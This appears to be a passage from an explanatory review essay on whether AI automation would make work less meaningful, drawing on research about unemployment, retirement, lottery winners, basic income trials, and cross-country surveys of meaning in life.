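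How meaningful work feels also varies within a single job. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) adapted Graeber's idea to individual tasks. They asked 202 American workers about tasks they knew well, including whether each felt pointless and whether anything important would change if they stopped doing it. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but saw less meaning in recording patients' details and vital signs.

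The more pointless a task seemed, the more workers wanted AI to take it over. When a task's pointlessness rating was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between ratings), workers' desire to hand it over was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought AI would need less human help with such tasks. As Ghia and colleagues note, a task that feels pointless, such as recording vital signs, may still matter. But if AI took over only tasks that feel pointless, people could work fewer hours and find each hour more meaningful.

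### Does AI take the dull tasks or the valued ones?

The same workers' ratings suggest that AI won't take only the dull tasks. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used these ratings to study which valued tasks AI could perform or greatly speed up, judging AI's abilities from patents. The workers had rated only 171 tasks, so a language model estimated how they would rate about 10,000. The study then compared 3,179 computer-based tasks likely to be exposed to AI with 2,349 that were not.

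The exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to do the work. They included an art director's basic layouts and an actuary's probability tables for natural disasters. The less exposed tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, in-person contact and building relationships. One example is a counsellor helping a student whose personal troubles are affecting their studies. If that pattern lasts, the social contact in Jahoda's list may be safer from automation than the pleasure of making something.

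The result about creativity is the least reliable. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the human ratings, they confirmed the other six differences but not this one. The claim that AI threatens creative tasks in particular therefore rests on a language model's predictions of what workers would say. The researchers also counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They compared only computer tasks, so they didn't consider the dull physical work that robots might take.

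O'Neill and colleagues looked at whole occupations instead. Using a survey of 2.7 million people, they scored how good each of 417 occupations was by averaging the share of workers who were satisfied and the share who said their work made the world a better place. They then compared these scores with two estimates of each occupation's exposure to automation, one from 2013 and one from 2023.

With the 2013 estimates, the jobs that seemed likely to be automated were clearly the worse ones. An occupation certain to be automated scored about 17 percentage points lower than one at no risk, and exposure accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation between occupations. With the 2023 estimates, which concern language models, the more exposed occupations scored very slightly higher, and exposure accounted for only 1 per cent of the variation. These figures suggest that automation no longer mainly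 threatens bad jobs, though they don't show that AI mainly threatens the best ones.

Some of this change comes from different definitions. The 2013 estimates gave the probability that computers would take over an occupation, while the 2023 estimates gave the share of its tasks that language models and related software could do in half the time. An occupation can score highly on the newer measure without being at risk of disappearing. O'Neill and colleagues name therapists among the professions under threat, but a tool that halves the time a therapist spends on notes might leave more time for patients. The satisfaction figures in both comparisons also date from 2013 to 2015, so they can't show how people feel about doing these jobs with AI.

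Employers usually decide what to automate, and they base the decision on cost and quality. Ghia and colleagues describe what workers would choose, but few workers get to make the choice. Neither study supports the idea that machines will naturally take the tedious work and leave people the rest.

### When a machine could do the job but doesn't

AI might make a job less meaningful without taking over any of it. In *Replaceable but Employed*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Gans (2026) models how this could happen. Workers in the model value producing something useful, and they also value the difference their own performance makes compared with what would have happened without them. If a village's only doctor falls ill, patients go untreated. Once a machine can treat them equally well, even if nobody ever buys it, they no longer depend on the doctor, though the doctor's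 work does them as much good as before.

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital employs a translator to put its leaflets into Polish. She could earn 50 elsewhere in a job that means nothing to her. She values the leaflets' help to patients at 5, and the fact that they wouldn't exist without her at another 10, so she is willing to do the job for 35. A translation machine would cost its developer 40 to run, so the hospital keeps the translator. Then the developer demonstrates the machine in public.

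1. The translator realises that the leaflets could exist without her, and the 10 disappears.
2. She now needs 45 to stay, because the job gives her only 5 besides her pay.
3. The machine, at 40, has become cheaper than the translator.
4. The developer can charge the hospital up to 45, and makes a profit of up to 5.

The leaflets are no better than before and the machine is no cheaper to run. The leaflets used to cost society 35, which is the 50 the translator could have earned elsewhere minus the 15 that her satisfaction in the job was worth. They now cost 40, so society is worse off by 5, but the developer has still made money. For this kind of reason, a developer may profit from demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it, according to another version of Gans's abstract.

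Wages don't always adjust this way. If the translator's contract already paid her 39, she would lose the 4 she had been getting above her minimum, and the hospital would have to pay her another 6 to keep her. Gans also finds that developers have an extra incentive to work on tasks whose meaning the machine removes, which can direct development toward more meaningful, lower-paid work. That is roughly the opposite of what the workers in Ghia and colleagues' study wanted.

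In the model, people care about being hard to replace. In reality, many do, but most workers already know a colleague could take over tomorrow, and they still take pride in their work. People also cook for their friends even though a restaurant could do it better. The effect should therefore be strongest for workers with rare skills who had good reason to think nobody else would do the job.

It's also unclear whether every loss of this kind is a harm. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) reports that Gans counts meaning as a benefit even when it rests on beliefs that an honest demonstration would correct. If a machine could already translate the leaflets, the translator was wrong to think they depended on her. She has lost something real if a life is meaningful whenever it feels meaningful, but if people can be mistaken about meaning, she may only have learned the truth.

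The closest experimental evidence shows a small effect. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to judge the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. The researchers told some participants that a human professional had written the slogans and others that an AI system had. Those told that an AI had written them found the task less meaningful, by 0.07 of a standard deviation. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, a relative fall of about 13 per cent. This drop came mainly from the Dutch participants.

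This experiment isn't quite a test of Gans's model, because the participants judged slogans for a few minutes rather than practising a craft they had spent years learning. Many in both groups presumably also already knew that AI can write slogans, so the comparison can't show the effect of first finding out. Nikolova and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on a different task in which an AI label increased people's effort.

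Evidence from real workplaces also suggests a modest loss, at least with older machines. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 study of twenty European countries, which found that as robot use rose by an average of 389 per cent between 2005 and 2020, the average worker's sense that their job was meaningful fell by 3.5 per cent. However, those robots were in use, while Gans is concerned with machines that may never be put to work.

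If Gans is even partly right, governments would find it harder to replace lost jobs with ones created for the workers' benefit. O'Neill and colleagues suggest using the gains from AI to guarantee people jobs in areas such as mental health support, education and environmental restoration. They worry that a basic income would provide security but leave a "meaning vacuum". A guaranteed job would give people the time structure and company that Jahoda described. But someone who clears a riverbank by hand, knowing that a machine could do it much faster, may not feel needed.

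## How do people fare when they lose work or no longer need it?

Jacobs could only ask workers to imagine life without their jobs, but many people already live without one. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, four Google DeepMind employees (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on five groups who lack an ordinary job or could do without one: unemployed people, lottery winners, retirees, citizens of the Gulf states, and people who depend on a spouse's income. They conclude that people do better without ordinary work if they chose to stop, if other activities provide what a job used to, and if their society neither looks down on jobless people nor leaves them poor.

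### Unemployed people

Losing a job usually makes people less satisfied with their lives. The fall is larger than the lost income can explain, and it deepens the longer a person stays out of work. It may also persist after they find work again. One American study contradicts this, but German researchers who used the same methods found that people were still less satisfied at least five years after returning to work.

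Daily mood is a different matter. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time workers and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Each person divided the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, and rated how strongly they had felt four positive and four negative emotions during each one, from 0 to 10. The researchers then calculated a mood score for the whole day:

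A = Σ hⱼ (Pⱼ − Nⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the share of waking time the person spent on activity j, Pⱼ is the average rating of the positive emotions during it, and Nⱼ is the average rating of the negative ones.

The workers rated their life satisfaction at 7.1 out of 10 on average, and the unemployed people rated theirs at 4.6. But their mood scores were almost identical, at 4.23 for the workers and 4.24 for the unemployed.

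Two effects cancelled each other out. Unemployed people felt worse than workers during almost every activity, from eating to watching television. If workers had kept their schedule but felt as bad as the unemployed during everything except work, their mood score would have fallen by 0.45. But work had the lowest mood score of any activity in the workers' day, and the unemployed had that time for other things, which raised their score by 0.46. On Sundays, when most workers were also free, workers were in a better mood than the unemployed. Hoang and Knabe later found that unemployed people in Britain enjoyed their day more on average than people with jobs.

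The unemployed Germans' use of time is relevant to step 3 of the argument, that people freed from need would turn to questions of identity and meaning. They slept longer than the workers, did more housework, saw more of their friends, and watched television for 2 hours 37 minutes a day, about an hour more. They spent eight minutes a day on further education, compared with the workers' five. However, they were hardly free from need, since their households lived on about €890 a month, less than a third of what the workers' households had.

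Only about 15 per cent of the unemployed people approached agreed to be interviewed, and the unhappiest may have refused. The mood score also leaves out purpose. Its positive emotions were relaxed, happy, comfortable and entertained, so a pleasant but pointless day would score well. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hoang and Knabe wrote that most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days but suffer when asked to reflect on their lives.

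Unemployment can also damage people's health. Sick people are more likely to lose their jobs, so to test whether job loss causes illness, researchers study workplaces that closed, where healthy and sick employees all had to leave. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) used Danish records on 33,070 men who had steady full-time jobs at private-sector workplaces that shut between 1986 and 2002. It compared them with men at workplaces that were neither closing nor shrinking. The researchers used each man's age, education, pay, industry, medical history and other details to estimate the probability p that he would be working at a plant about to close. They then weighted each man in the comparison group by p/(1 − p), so that those who most resembled the men who lost their jobs counted most.

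In the year of the closure, 36 out of every 10,000 men who lost their jobs died, against 20 in the comparison group, an increase of 84 per cent. Over the following two decades, the displaced men's death rate was 10 per cent higher. Chan and colleagues cite the published version of the study, which puts the two increases at 79 and 11 per cent. The long-run figure covers all twenty years combined, so it doesn't show that the men were still 11 per cent more likely to die in the twentieth year.

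Deaths from heart and circulatory disease more than doubled in the first year after job loss. Suicides, fatal traffic accidents and alcohol-related deaths also rose because of job loss, but cancer deaths did not. This suggests that stress and drinking caused much of the harm. The country had a generous welfare state, though the men may still have lost a good part of their income.

*In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2020) found that for every 10,000 men who lose their jobs, 115 more people die over the next two decades, 40 per cent of them the men's partners.

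Money makes a large difference to how badly job loss affects people. In a study that Chan and colleagues describe, plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who have stronger safety nets. Savings protected the Americans, but made no measurable difference in Europe. Other researchers found that job loss had less effect on suicide and self-reported health in American states with more generous unemployment benefits. These results support Fryer's view that unemployment hurts people largely by making them poor and insecure.

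### Lottery winners and retirees

Between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working in the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed. The average prize in the Swedish study was a little under $400,000 in today's money. At a return of 4 per cent, that yields about $16,000 a year, so few of those winners could have retired in comfort. But in one of the American studies the average prize was $7.2 million, and those who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million.

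This seems to conflict with Jacobs's survey, in which about three-quarters of workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income no higher than their pay. Part of the explanation is that many of his respondents planned to find other paid work. Some winners who kept working also worked less than before. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours. Over their lifetimes, winners spend about 11 per cent of their unearned income on extra free time.

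Chan and colleagues take the winners' behaviour as evidence that work has value beyond the pay. It probably does, especially for winners whose jobs were rewarding or central to their identity, who were the most likely to keep working. But a winner might also keep working because his friends are at work during the day, or because he would be embarrassed to retire at forty. The figures show what winners chose, but not whether those who kept working were happier than they would have been if they had quit.

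Most retirees have stopped working altogether, and in large American surveys more than 90 per cent say they are satisfied with their lives. The psychologist Mo Wang tracked people as they retired and found that the wellbeing of about 70 per cent changed little. For about 25 per cent it fell and then recovered, and for about 5 per cent it improved steadily. Many in this last group had left stressful or unpleasant jobs. Wang found no group whose wellbeing declined permanently, but his samples included only people who lived at least eight years or so after retiring, so the results leave out those who died sooner.

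Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they were forced to retire, for example because they fell ill, lost their job or had to care for a relative. They report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to retire, even after researchers account for differences in health and income. People who are miserable in retirement may also be more inclined to remember it as something they didn't want, which could explain some of the difference.

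Retirement also seems to weaken memory and other mental abilities. The economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries whose pension rules encourage people to retire at different ages. Those rules affect when people retire but don't depend on any one person's mental ability, so they help researchers separate the effects of retirement from its causes. Rohwedder and Willis found that early retirement led to a significant drop in cognitive ability, and later studies in Britain and the United States had similar results. This is probably because people stop practising the skills their jobs demanded. If so, a retired accountant who learns Portuguese may be better protected against decline than one who stays in a dull part-time job.

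Retirement's effect on purpose depends on the job. On average, retired people have a slightly weaker sense of purpose than people still working, but Stevenson cites research showing that lower-income workers gain meaning and purpose when they retire. Many of the people who would gain most from retiring may therefore be the least able to afford it.

High achievers may be more at risk of depression when they stop working. In *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, Stephen Hills (2026), a former president of *The Washington Post*, argues that retirement is a test case for job loss from AI. He describes a Swedish study in which retirees whose self-esteem had depended on success at work were more prone to depressive symptoms. In a Chinese study of more than 3,000 retirees, former leaders of state work units were more depressed than their peers, though those who stayed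 socially active were partly protected.

Hills claims that the psychological mechanism is the same whether a job ends through retirement, redundancy or automation. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that people who choose to retire do much better than people who have to. His claim is better supported for people who had built their identity on their work, since he interviewed more than 100 executives, founders, lawyers and athletes for a book about them. Wang's results suggest that such people are a minority.

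### Retiring from unemployment

Retired and unemployed people both have plenty of free time and no job, but retired people are mostly content and unemployed people are not. The two groups also differ in age, income and much else, so the best way to find out why one is more content is to follow people who move from unemployment into retirement without going back to work.

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used a German survey that interviews the same people every year to compare 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years when they retired with about 2,100 people who retired from a job. At retirement, average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 out of 10 among the long-term unemployed and stayed at 7.2 among those leaving a job.

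Very little else in the unemployed people's lives had changed. They had as much free time as before and much the same daily routine. Their average household income, adjusted for household size, rose by about 6 per cent, from roughly €1,210 to €1,280 a month, and their satisfaction with their health rose slightly. After the researchers accounted for these changes and other differences, men with no earlier long spell of unemployment still gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from a job. Women with no earlier long spell showed no clear gain.

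Hetschko and colleagues explain the rise with a theory in which a person's wellbeing has two parts. One depends on what they consume and how much leisure they have, and the other, called identity utility and written I, depends on whether they live up to what society expects of people like them. Society expects people of working age to have jobs but doesn't expect this of retired people, so:

I(working age, no job) < I(working age, job) = I(retirement age, no job)

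Workers tend to feel no better or worse when they retire, but unemployed people feel better because being without a job is no longer a failure. On this account, much of the misery of unemployment comes from the expectation that they should be working, which no longer applies once their pension begins.

A rival explanation is that retirement brings security. A pension lasts for life and can't be cut if the pensioner turns down a job. Unemployed people deal with officials, worry about their benefits and often apply for jobs they won't get. This explanation would fit Fryer's theory as well as the social norm does. But it can't account for the whole gain. Between 1986 and 2008, Germany let unemployed people aged 58 or over claim benefits without having to accept job offers, so many people in the study had already escaped some of that pressure. The difference between men and women also fits the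 norm better, because men face more pressure to have a job, while insecurity should affect both.

The researchers' claims have become more modest. In 2011 they wrote that the norm to work was "solely responsible" for the long-lasting harm of unemployment. They argued that a lack of time structure or social contact couldn't matter much in the long run, because satisfaction recovered on retirement even though neither changed. On a poster about the published study, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) wrote that loss of identity explains the harm "at least to some extent". The later claim is safer because life satisfaction doesn't measure purpose or mental sharpness, so a person could become more satisfied on retiring and still lack some of Jahoda's latent benefits of work.

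The result also complicates the claim that choice is what matters. Germans on means-tested benefits had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, and the gain was larger among people whose retirement was triggered by an outside event than in the sample as a whole. These people had not chosen to lose their jobs or to retire. Being released from an expectation can apparently help people even when they didn't choose to be released.

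Other studies that Chan and colleagues cite point to social norms too. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when unemployed people passed their country's early retirement age, although their state payments did not increase significantly. Unemployment does more damage in countries where people believe more strongly that everyone should work. In Britain, it hurts people less when their partner or many people of the same sex in their region are also out of work, even though high local unemployment makes it harder to find another job.

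This is the most hopeful evidence for a post-work society. If nobody had to work and nobody looked down on people who didn't, part of the distress of unemployment might disappear. But norms change slowly, and these would probably last a long time if AI took only some people's jobs. Being unemployed alongside many others also doesn't protect people's physical health. Browning and Heinesen found that job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high.

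Retirees may also escape blame because other people think they have earned their rest. A 24-year-old who has never had a job can't claim to have done her share of the work. She may not escape blame until people stop believing that anyone owes a share, which would be a much bigger change than reaching retirement age.

### Security from the state or a spouse

The Gulf states have tried to provide people with status as well as money through government jobs. In 2001, most of these countries employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. The jobs were secure and well paid, with light workloads. Across Arab countries, public employees report greater happiness and life satisfaction than private employees. Young people in the Gulf have often preferred to stay unemployed until a government job came up.

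This shows that a well-paid job with short hours is pleasant, but not whether Gulf citizens would be worse off if they received the same money and stayed at home. A better test of state-provided work comes from the United States, where the Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men on conservation projects during the Depression. The economist Anna Aizer and her colleagues found that taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent. They found similar effects in a randomised trial of Job Corps, a modern programme with a similar aim. But the conservation workers left with experience they could offer other employers, and that experience would be worth much less if employers no longer needed people.

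The Gulf also shows what can happen when a state that supports its citizens runs short of money. After oil prices fell in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private jobs, but many refused the lower pay. When governments cut subsidies on necessities and people protested, the authorities often responded with restrictions and repression. Citizens who live on the state's oil revenue have little to bargain with, and people who lived on the output of someone else's machines would be in much the same position.

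People who depend on a spouse face a smaller version of this risk. After a divorce past fifty, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent. Women lose more largely because they have more often given up years of pay to raise children. Women with their own income are more likely to leave a marriage, but only if it is unhappy.

Dependence doesn't have to make people unhappy while the arrangement lasts. In a study of American mothers, wellbeing depended most on whether they were doing what they wanted to do. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job had the poorest wellbeing, worse than mothers who had to work and would rather have been at home. Keynes feared for humanity because he saw well-off wives with nothing to do, but he didn't ask how many of them had wanted to do something else.

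### How much activity is enough?

If people need organised activity, they may not need much. Among older adults, the benefits of volunteering appear at about one hour a week, and more than two hours adds little. Chan and colleagues cite studies that link volunteering to better physical and mental health, sharper thinking and more purpose, especially when people do a variety of things and feel appreciated. Stevenson reports that in a Japanese government survey, *ikigai*, a person's sense of what makes life worth living, was much more closely related to taking part in volunteering and community life than to income.

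People who are already healthy and cheerful are more likely to volunteer, so these figures probably exaggerate the benefits of volunteering. An hour a week at a food bank may also help a pensioner with friends, savings and forty years of work behind her more than it would help someone with none of these.

There is less evidence on small amounts of paid work. Hetschko and colleagues cite research by the economist Steffen Rätzel in which life satisfaction rises with working hours up to a point and then falls. Chan and colleagues suggest that the light workloads of Gulf public employees may have been enough to sustain their wellbeing, but note that generous pay and benefits may have raised it.

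A job of a few hours a week might help because it provides some structure and company, or because it lets a person answer "I work at the library" when asked what they do. In the second case, the job helps by satisfying a norm, and people would need it less if the norm weakened. More intensive activity isn't always better. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, while those who raise their grandchildren often suffer from the strain.

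### A thousand dollars a month

Chan and colleagues left out trials of basic income because most participants still work and need to. The trials are still useful because researchers choose at random who gets the money. In one of the largest, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison. According to the University of Toronto, OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million that participants received, and their average household income was $29,000 a year. Their average age was 30, and 58 per cent had a job at the start, according to the US Administration for Children and Families.

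People who got the larger payment worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group and used the time for leisure, CBS News reported. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, who ran the trial, called this a moderate effect and found no sign that people had replaced the lost work with other productive activities. Recipients' wellbeing was higher than the comparison group's in the first year but then returned to the same level. Stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell at first but then returned, according to OpenResearch's report, as quoted by Futurism.

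OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients of the money came to see more value in work for its own sake. It also reports that they were more likely than the comparison group to say that people should have to work to qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Perhaps the extra money let them think about what they wanted from a job besides the pay.

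A basic income trial that paid people $36,000 over three years produced no lasting improvement in their wellbeing, a result critics of basic income can cite. The trial is good evidence about topping up the incomes of people who work, but weak evidence about people who would never need to, because the payments were too small to live on and everyone knew when they would end. A 30-year-old who gave up her job in the second year would have had to explain the gap to employers in the fourth.

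### How closely do these groups resemble a post-work society?

Each group has something in common with people in a post-work society, but all of them live among people who still work.

| Group | What is similar | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | They can't get the work they want | Most are short of money, and others expect them to find a job |
| Lottery winners | They suddenly have money they didn't earn | They chose to play, and can return to work if they get bored |
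| Retirees | They have an income and no job, often for decades | They are older, and can look back on a working life |
| Gulf citizens in public jobs | A rich state supports them whether or not it needs their labour | They still have a workplace, colleagues and a title |
| Dependent spouses | Someone else's income pays for what they need | Many do a great deal of unpaid work at home |
| Basic income recipients | They get regular money with no conditions | The payments are small and temporary |

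The differences in age and choice are the most serious. Retirees show that people can live contentedly without a job for twenty years, but their ambitions may have faded with age. A 25-year-old has to decide what to become as well as how to fill the day. People who choose to stop working usually have some idea of what they will do next, so any difference between willing and unwilling retirees may partly reflect whether they had plans.

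Chan and colleagues are right that choice matters, though the German retirees show that having a choice isn't the only way to avoid the harm. A society could protect some choice by keeping paid work available to people who want it, even if machines could do it more cheaply. That would matter most to committed workers, such as those in Jacobs's survey who refused every offer to leave their job.

Their evidence does not fully support their conclusion that a basic income would fall significantly short. They base it on people who lost their wages, people who had money but kept working, and people who depended on an unreliable provider. None of these groups consists of adults in the prime of life who have a secure income and live among others in the same position. The closest people today are probably those who save heavily and retire in their thirties or forties, whom Chan and colleagues name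 as a subject for future research. Even they would be an unusual sample, since anyone who can save half their pay for fifteen years already has a plan and the discipline to follow it.

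## Do people turn to questions of meaning as they grow richer?

If step 3 is right, whole societies will turn to questions of identity and meaning once survival is secure, not only the few people who can already live without a job. No country has reached that point, but some are much richer and safer than others, so researchers can test this prediction by comparing countries, or generations who grew up in different conditions.

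The existential struggle could take three forms. As people grow richer, they might ask more often what life is for, have less meaning in life, or suffer from lacking it. These don't have to go together. A retired engineer who reads philosophy every evening may think about meaning constantly and enjoy it, while her neighbour sees no particular purpose in his life and isn't bothered. Frankl's term "existential vacuum" refers to lacking meaning and being unhappy about it.

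Psychologists distinguish between having meaning and looking for it. *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (Steger, Frazier and colleagues, 2006) introduced a test that measures the two separately. People rate ten statements from 1 to 7, such as "I understand my life's meaning" and "I am always looking to find my life's purpose". Most international surveys have room for only one or two questions about meaning, so their results depend heavily on which questions they include.

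### Maslow's hierarchy of needs

The psychologist Abraham Maslow gave the best-known reason to expect people to turn to questions of meaning as they grow richer. In 1943 he sorted human needs into five levels: bodily needs such as food and sleep, then safety, love and belonging, esteem, and finally self-actualisation, or becoming what one is capable of becoming. He argued that an unmet lower need dominates a person's thoughts, and that the next need emerges once that one is mostly satisfied. Maslow expected that even someone who was fed, safe, loved and respected would feel "a new discontent and restlessness" unless they were doing what they were fitted for.

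This is close to step 3, but self-actualisation isn't the same as meaning. A violinist who plays as well as she ever could may still wonder whether playing matters. Maslow was also less rigid than people often assume. Using figures he called arbitrary, he guessed that the average citizen had satisfied 85 per cent of their bodily needs, 50 per cent of their need for love and 10 per cent of their need for self-actualisation at the same time. He also accepted that people with strong ideals might give up everything else for them.

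Maslow's hierarchy of needs has not done well in tests. Maslow based his idea of self-actualised people partly on historical figures he admired, including Lincoln and Jefferson, so it may reflect his own values. In 1976 Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the available studies, mostly of employees, and found little evidence that needs form five levels or that satisfying one level leads people to pursue the next. Louis Tay and Ed Diener later used Gallup surveys from 123 countries and found that people tend to meet their basic needs first, but that friendship and respect contribute to wellbeing even when those needs remain unmet.

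### Inglehart and growing up secure

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart applied a similar idea to whole generations. He argued that people most value whatever was scarce when they were young, and that their basic values change little after early adulthood. He therefore expected people who grew up taking survival for granted to care less about material safety and more about self-expression, such as having a say in decisions and choosing how to live.

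He first measured this by asking people to choose the two most important of four goals for their country. He classed them as materialists if they chose maintaining order and fighting rising prices, as postmaterialists if they chose giving people more say in government and protecting free speech, and as mixed otherwise. In Western Europe in 1970, materialists far outnumbered postmaterialists among the oldest people, while postmaterialists were slightly ahead among those born after World War II.

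Inglehart reported in *Modernisation, Cultural Change and the Persistence of Traditional Values* that thirty years of further surveys showed a lasting difference between generations, rather than the young becoming more materialist as they aged. He tested the idea more widely with the World Values Survey, which grew out of a European survey in 1981 and had covered 80 countries by its fourth wave. He found a group of answers that tend to go together, which he called survival versus self-expression values. People at the survival end want a safe job with a good income more than a sense of accomplishment, and are more likely to reject foreigners and gay people. In post-industrial countries, younger people are much closer to the self-expression end than older people, but in agrarian countries age makes little difference.

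Critics have questioned what the four-goal test measures. If inflation is low and unemployment is high, a worried worker may not choose "fighting rising prices" and so could count as less materialist. When Harold Clarke and his colleagues replaced this goal with one about unemployment in survey experiments in Canada and Germany, many people's classification changed. Scott Flanagan argued that the test mixes attitudes to money with attitudes to authority, since someone can want order for reasons unrelated to being poor.

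Wealth isn't the only influence on values. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, a study of 65 societies, Inglehart and Wayne Baker found that a country's Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist past still affects its values after it develops.

The larger difficulty for step 3 is that valuing self-expression isn't the same as struggling with existential questions. A person can want free speech and interesting work without ever asking what their life is for. Inglehart's main results show that security changes people's priorities, but not that it makes them think about meaning.

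### Who thinks about the meaning of life?

The World Values Survey asks people how often they think about the meaning and purpose of life. According to the University of Michigan's *U-M World Values Study explores why religion endures*, Inglehart found that a growing share of people in advanced industrial societies spend time thinking about this. *The Rise of Postmaterialist Values and Changing Religious Orientations, Gender Roles*, an analysis of the 1981–82 survey in sixteen countries, found that postmaterialists think about it more than materialists do, even though they are less attached to traditional religion. Both results support the idea that secure people think about meaning more often.

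Comparing countries gives a different result. Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, found in the 2005–07 wave that people think about meaning more often in religious countries, which tend to be poorer. This was mostly because those countries have more religious individuals. When they accounted for how important religion was to each person, the difference between countries shrank by 87 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

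The same answer may also describe two different experiences. A devout farmer who often thinks about God's plan for him and a secular office worker who lies awake wondering if anything matters would both tick "often", though the farmer is thinking about an answer he already has. The survey therefore gives some support to the claim that people in rich countries have come to ask about meaning more often, but it can't show that they are struggling with it.

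### Less meaning in richer countries

In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, Oishi and Diener (2014) found that people in richer countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but fewer of them said that their lives had meaning. They used the 2007 Gallup World Poll, which covered more than 140,000 people in 132 countries and included the question "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" An article by Julie Beck on the religious news site WWRN lists Sierra Leone, Togo, Laos and Senegal among the countries near the top for meaning.

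Religion explained much of the difference. Richer countries were less religious, and people in less religious countries reported less meaning. This held after the researchers accounted for education, birth rates and individualism. Among rich countries, the United States and Ireland reported more meaning than Japan and France, which are less religious. In *Sacred and Secular*, Pippa Norris and Inglehart argue that religion stays strongest where people face threats to their survival and weakens among the prosperous. If so, people in rich countries may have less meaning in their lives because security has weakened religion.

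Stevenson compares income with several kinds of wellbeing. Across countries, average life satisfaction has a correlation of roughly 0.8 with the logarithm of income per person, so an increase from $10,000 to $20,000 a year goes with about the same gain in satisfaction as an increase from $50,000 to $100,000. Meaning doesn't rise with income in this way. Her chart of meaning uses the same Gallup question in 132 countries as Oishi and Diener, so it doesn't independently confirm their result. But she also finds little relationship between a country's income and how many people, on the previous day, felt proud of something, did something interesting or were bored.

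Stevenson concludes that money does very little to increase meaning, not that money is bad for it. In Japan, people with higher incomes report more *ikigai*, though income is much more weakly linked to *ikigai* than to life satisfaction. Stevenson suggests that meaning may fall if earning money leaves less time for friends, volunteering and church. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020, and most of the drop came before the pandemic.

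*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a newer survey of over 200,000 people in 22 countries, asked different questions and also found that people reported less meaning in countries with higher income per person. One item asked people to rate the statement "I understand my purpose in life" from 0 to 10. The averages below come from *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*, which also gives the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary within a country.

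| Country | Average purpose score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 8.36 | 2.11 |
| India | 8.04 | 2.99 |
| Brazil | 7.80 | 2.50 |
| Poland | 7.77 | 1.99 |
| Spain | 7.34 | 2.26 |
| Turkey | 7.20 | 2.97 |
| United States | 6.99 | 2.59 |
| Sweden | 6.65 | 2.54 |
| Japan | 5.67 | 2.29 |

Nigeria and Sweden differ by 1.71 points, which is less than the standard deviation in either country, so many Swedes report a stronger sense of purpose than many Nigerians. Turkey is poorer than Poland and Spain but scores lower than both. People may also understand the statement differently in different languages, and people in some cultures avoid the ends of a scale. VanderWeele and colleagues found that Japan still scored low on questions with only two possible answers, so its position isn't purely a result of people choosing middling numbers. The study included no low-income countries.

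The pattern can disappear when purpose is measured differently. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 1.2 million people in 162 countries, reports the same purpose score for the United States and Indonesia, 0.79 out of 1, and 0.80 for Norway. *Mapping Demographic Variations in Purpose and Meaning Across the World* reports that Indonesia ranked first for purpose and meaning in the Global Flourishing Study and the United States ranked seventeenth.

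### Richer people and richer countries

Kuppens and Pollet objected that Oishi and Diener had used country averages to support theories about individuals. Suppose that in a poor country 90 per cent of the poorer people and 94 per cent of the richer people say their lives have meaning, while in a rich country the figures are 80 and 84 per cent. Within each country, richer people are more likely to say their lives have meaning, but the overall share who say so is lower in the rich country.

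Kuppens and Pollet added each person's own income to the analysis of the Gallup data, using a scale with 28 steps above zero, and accounted for age, sex, marriage, religion and national wealth. Each step up the scale went with an increase of 0.004 in meaning. If they coded the answers as 0 for no and 1 for yes, someone at the top would be about 11 percentage points more likely than someone with no income to say that their life had meaning. *Identifying childhood correlates of adult purpose and meaning across 22 countries* reports that, in the newer survey, economic hardship in childhood generally went with less purpose and meaning in adulthood, although the United States and Argentina were exceptions.

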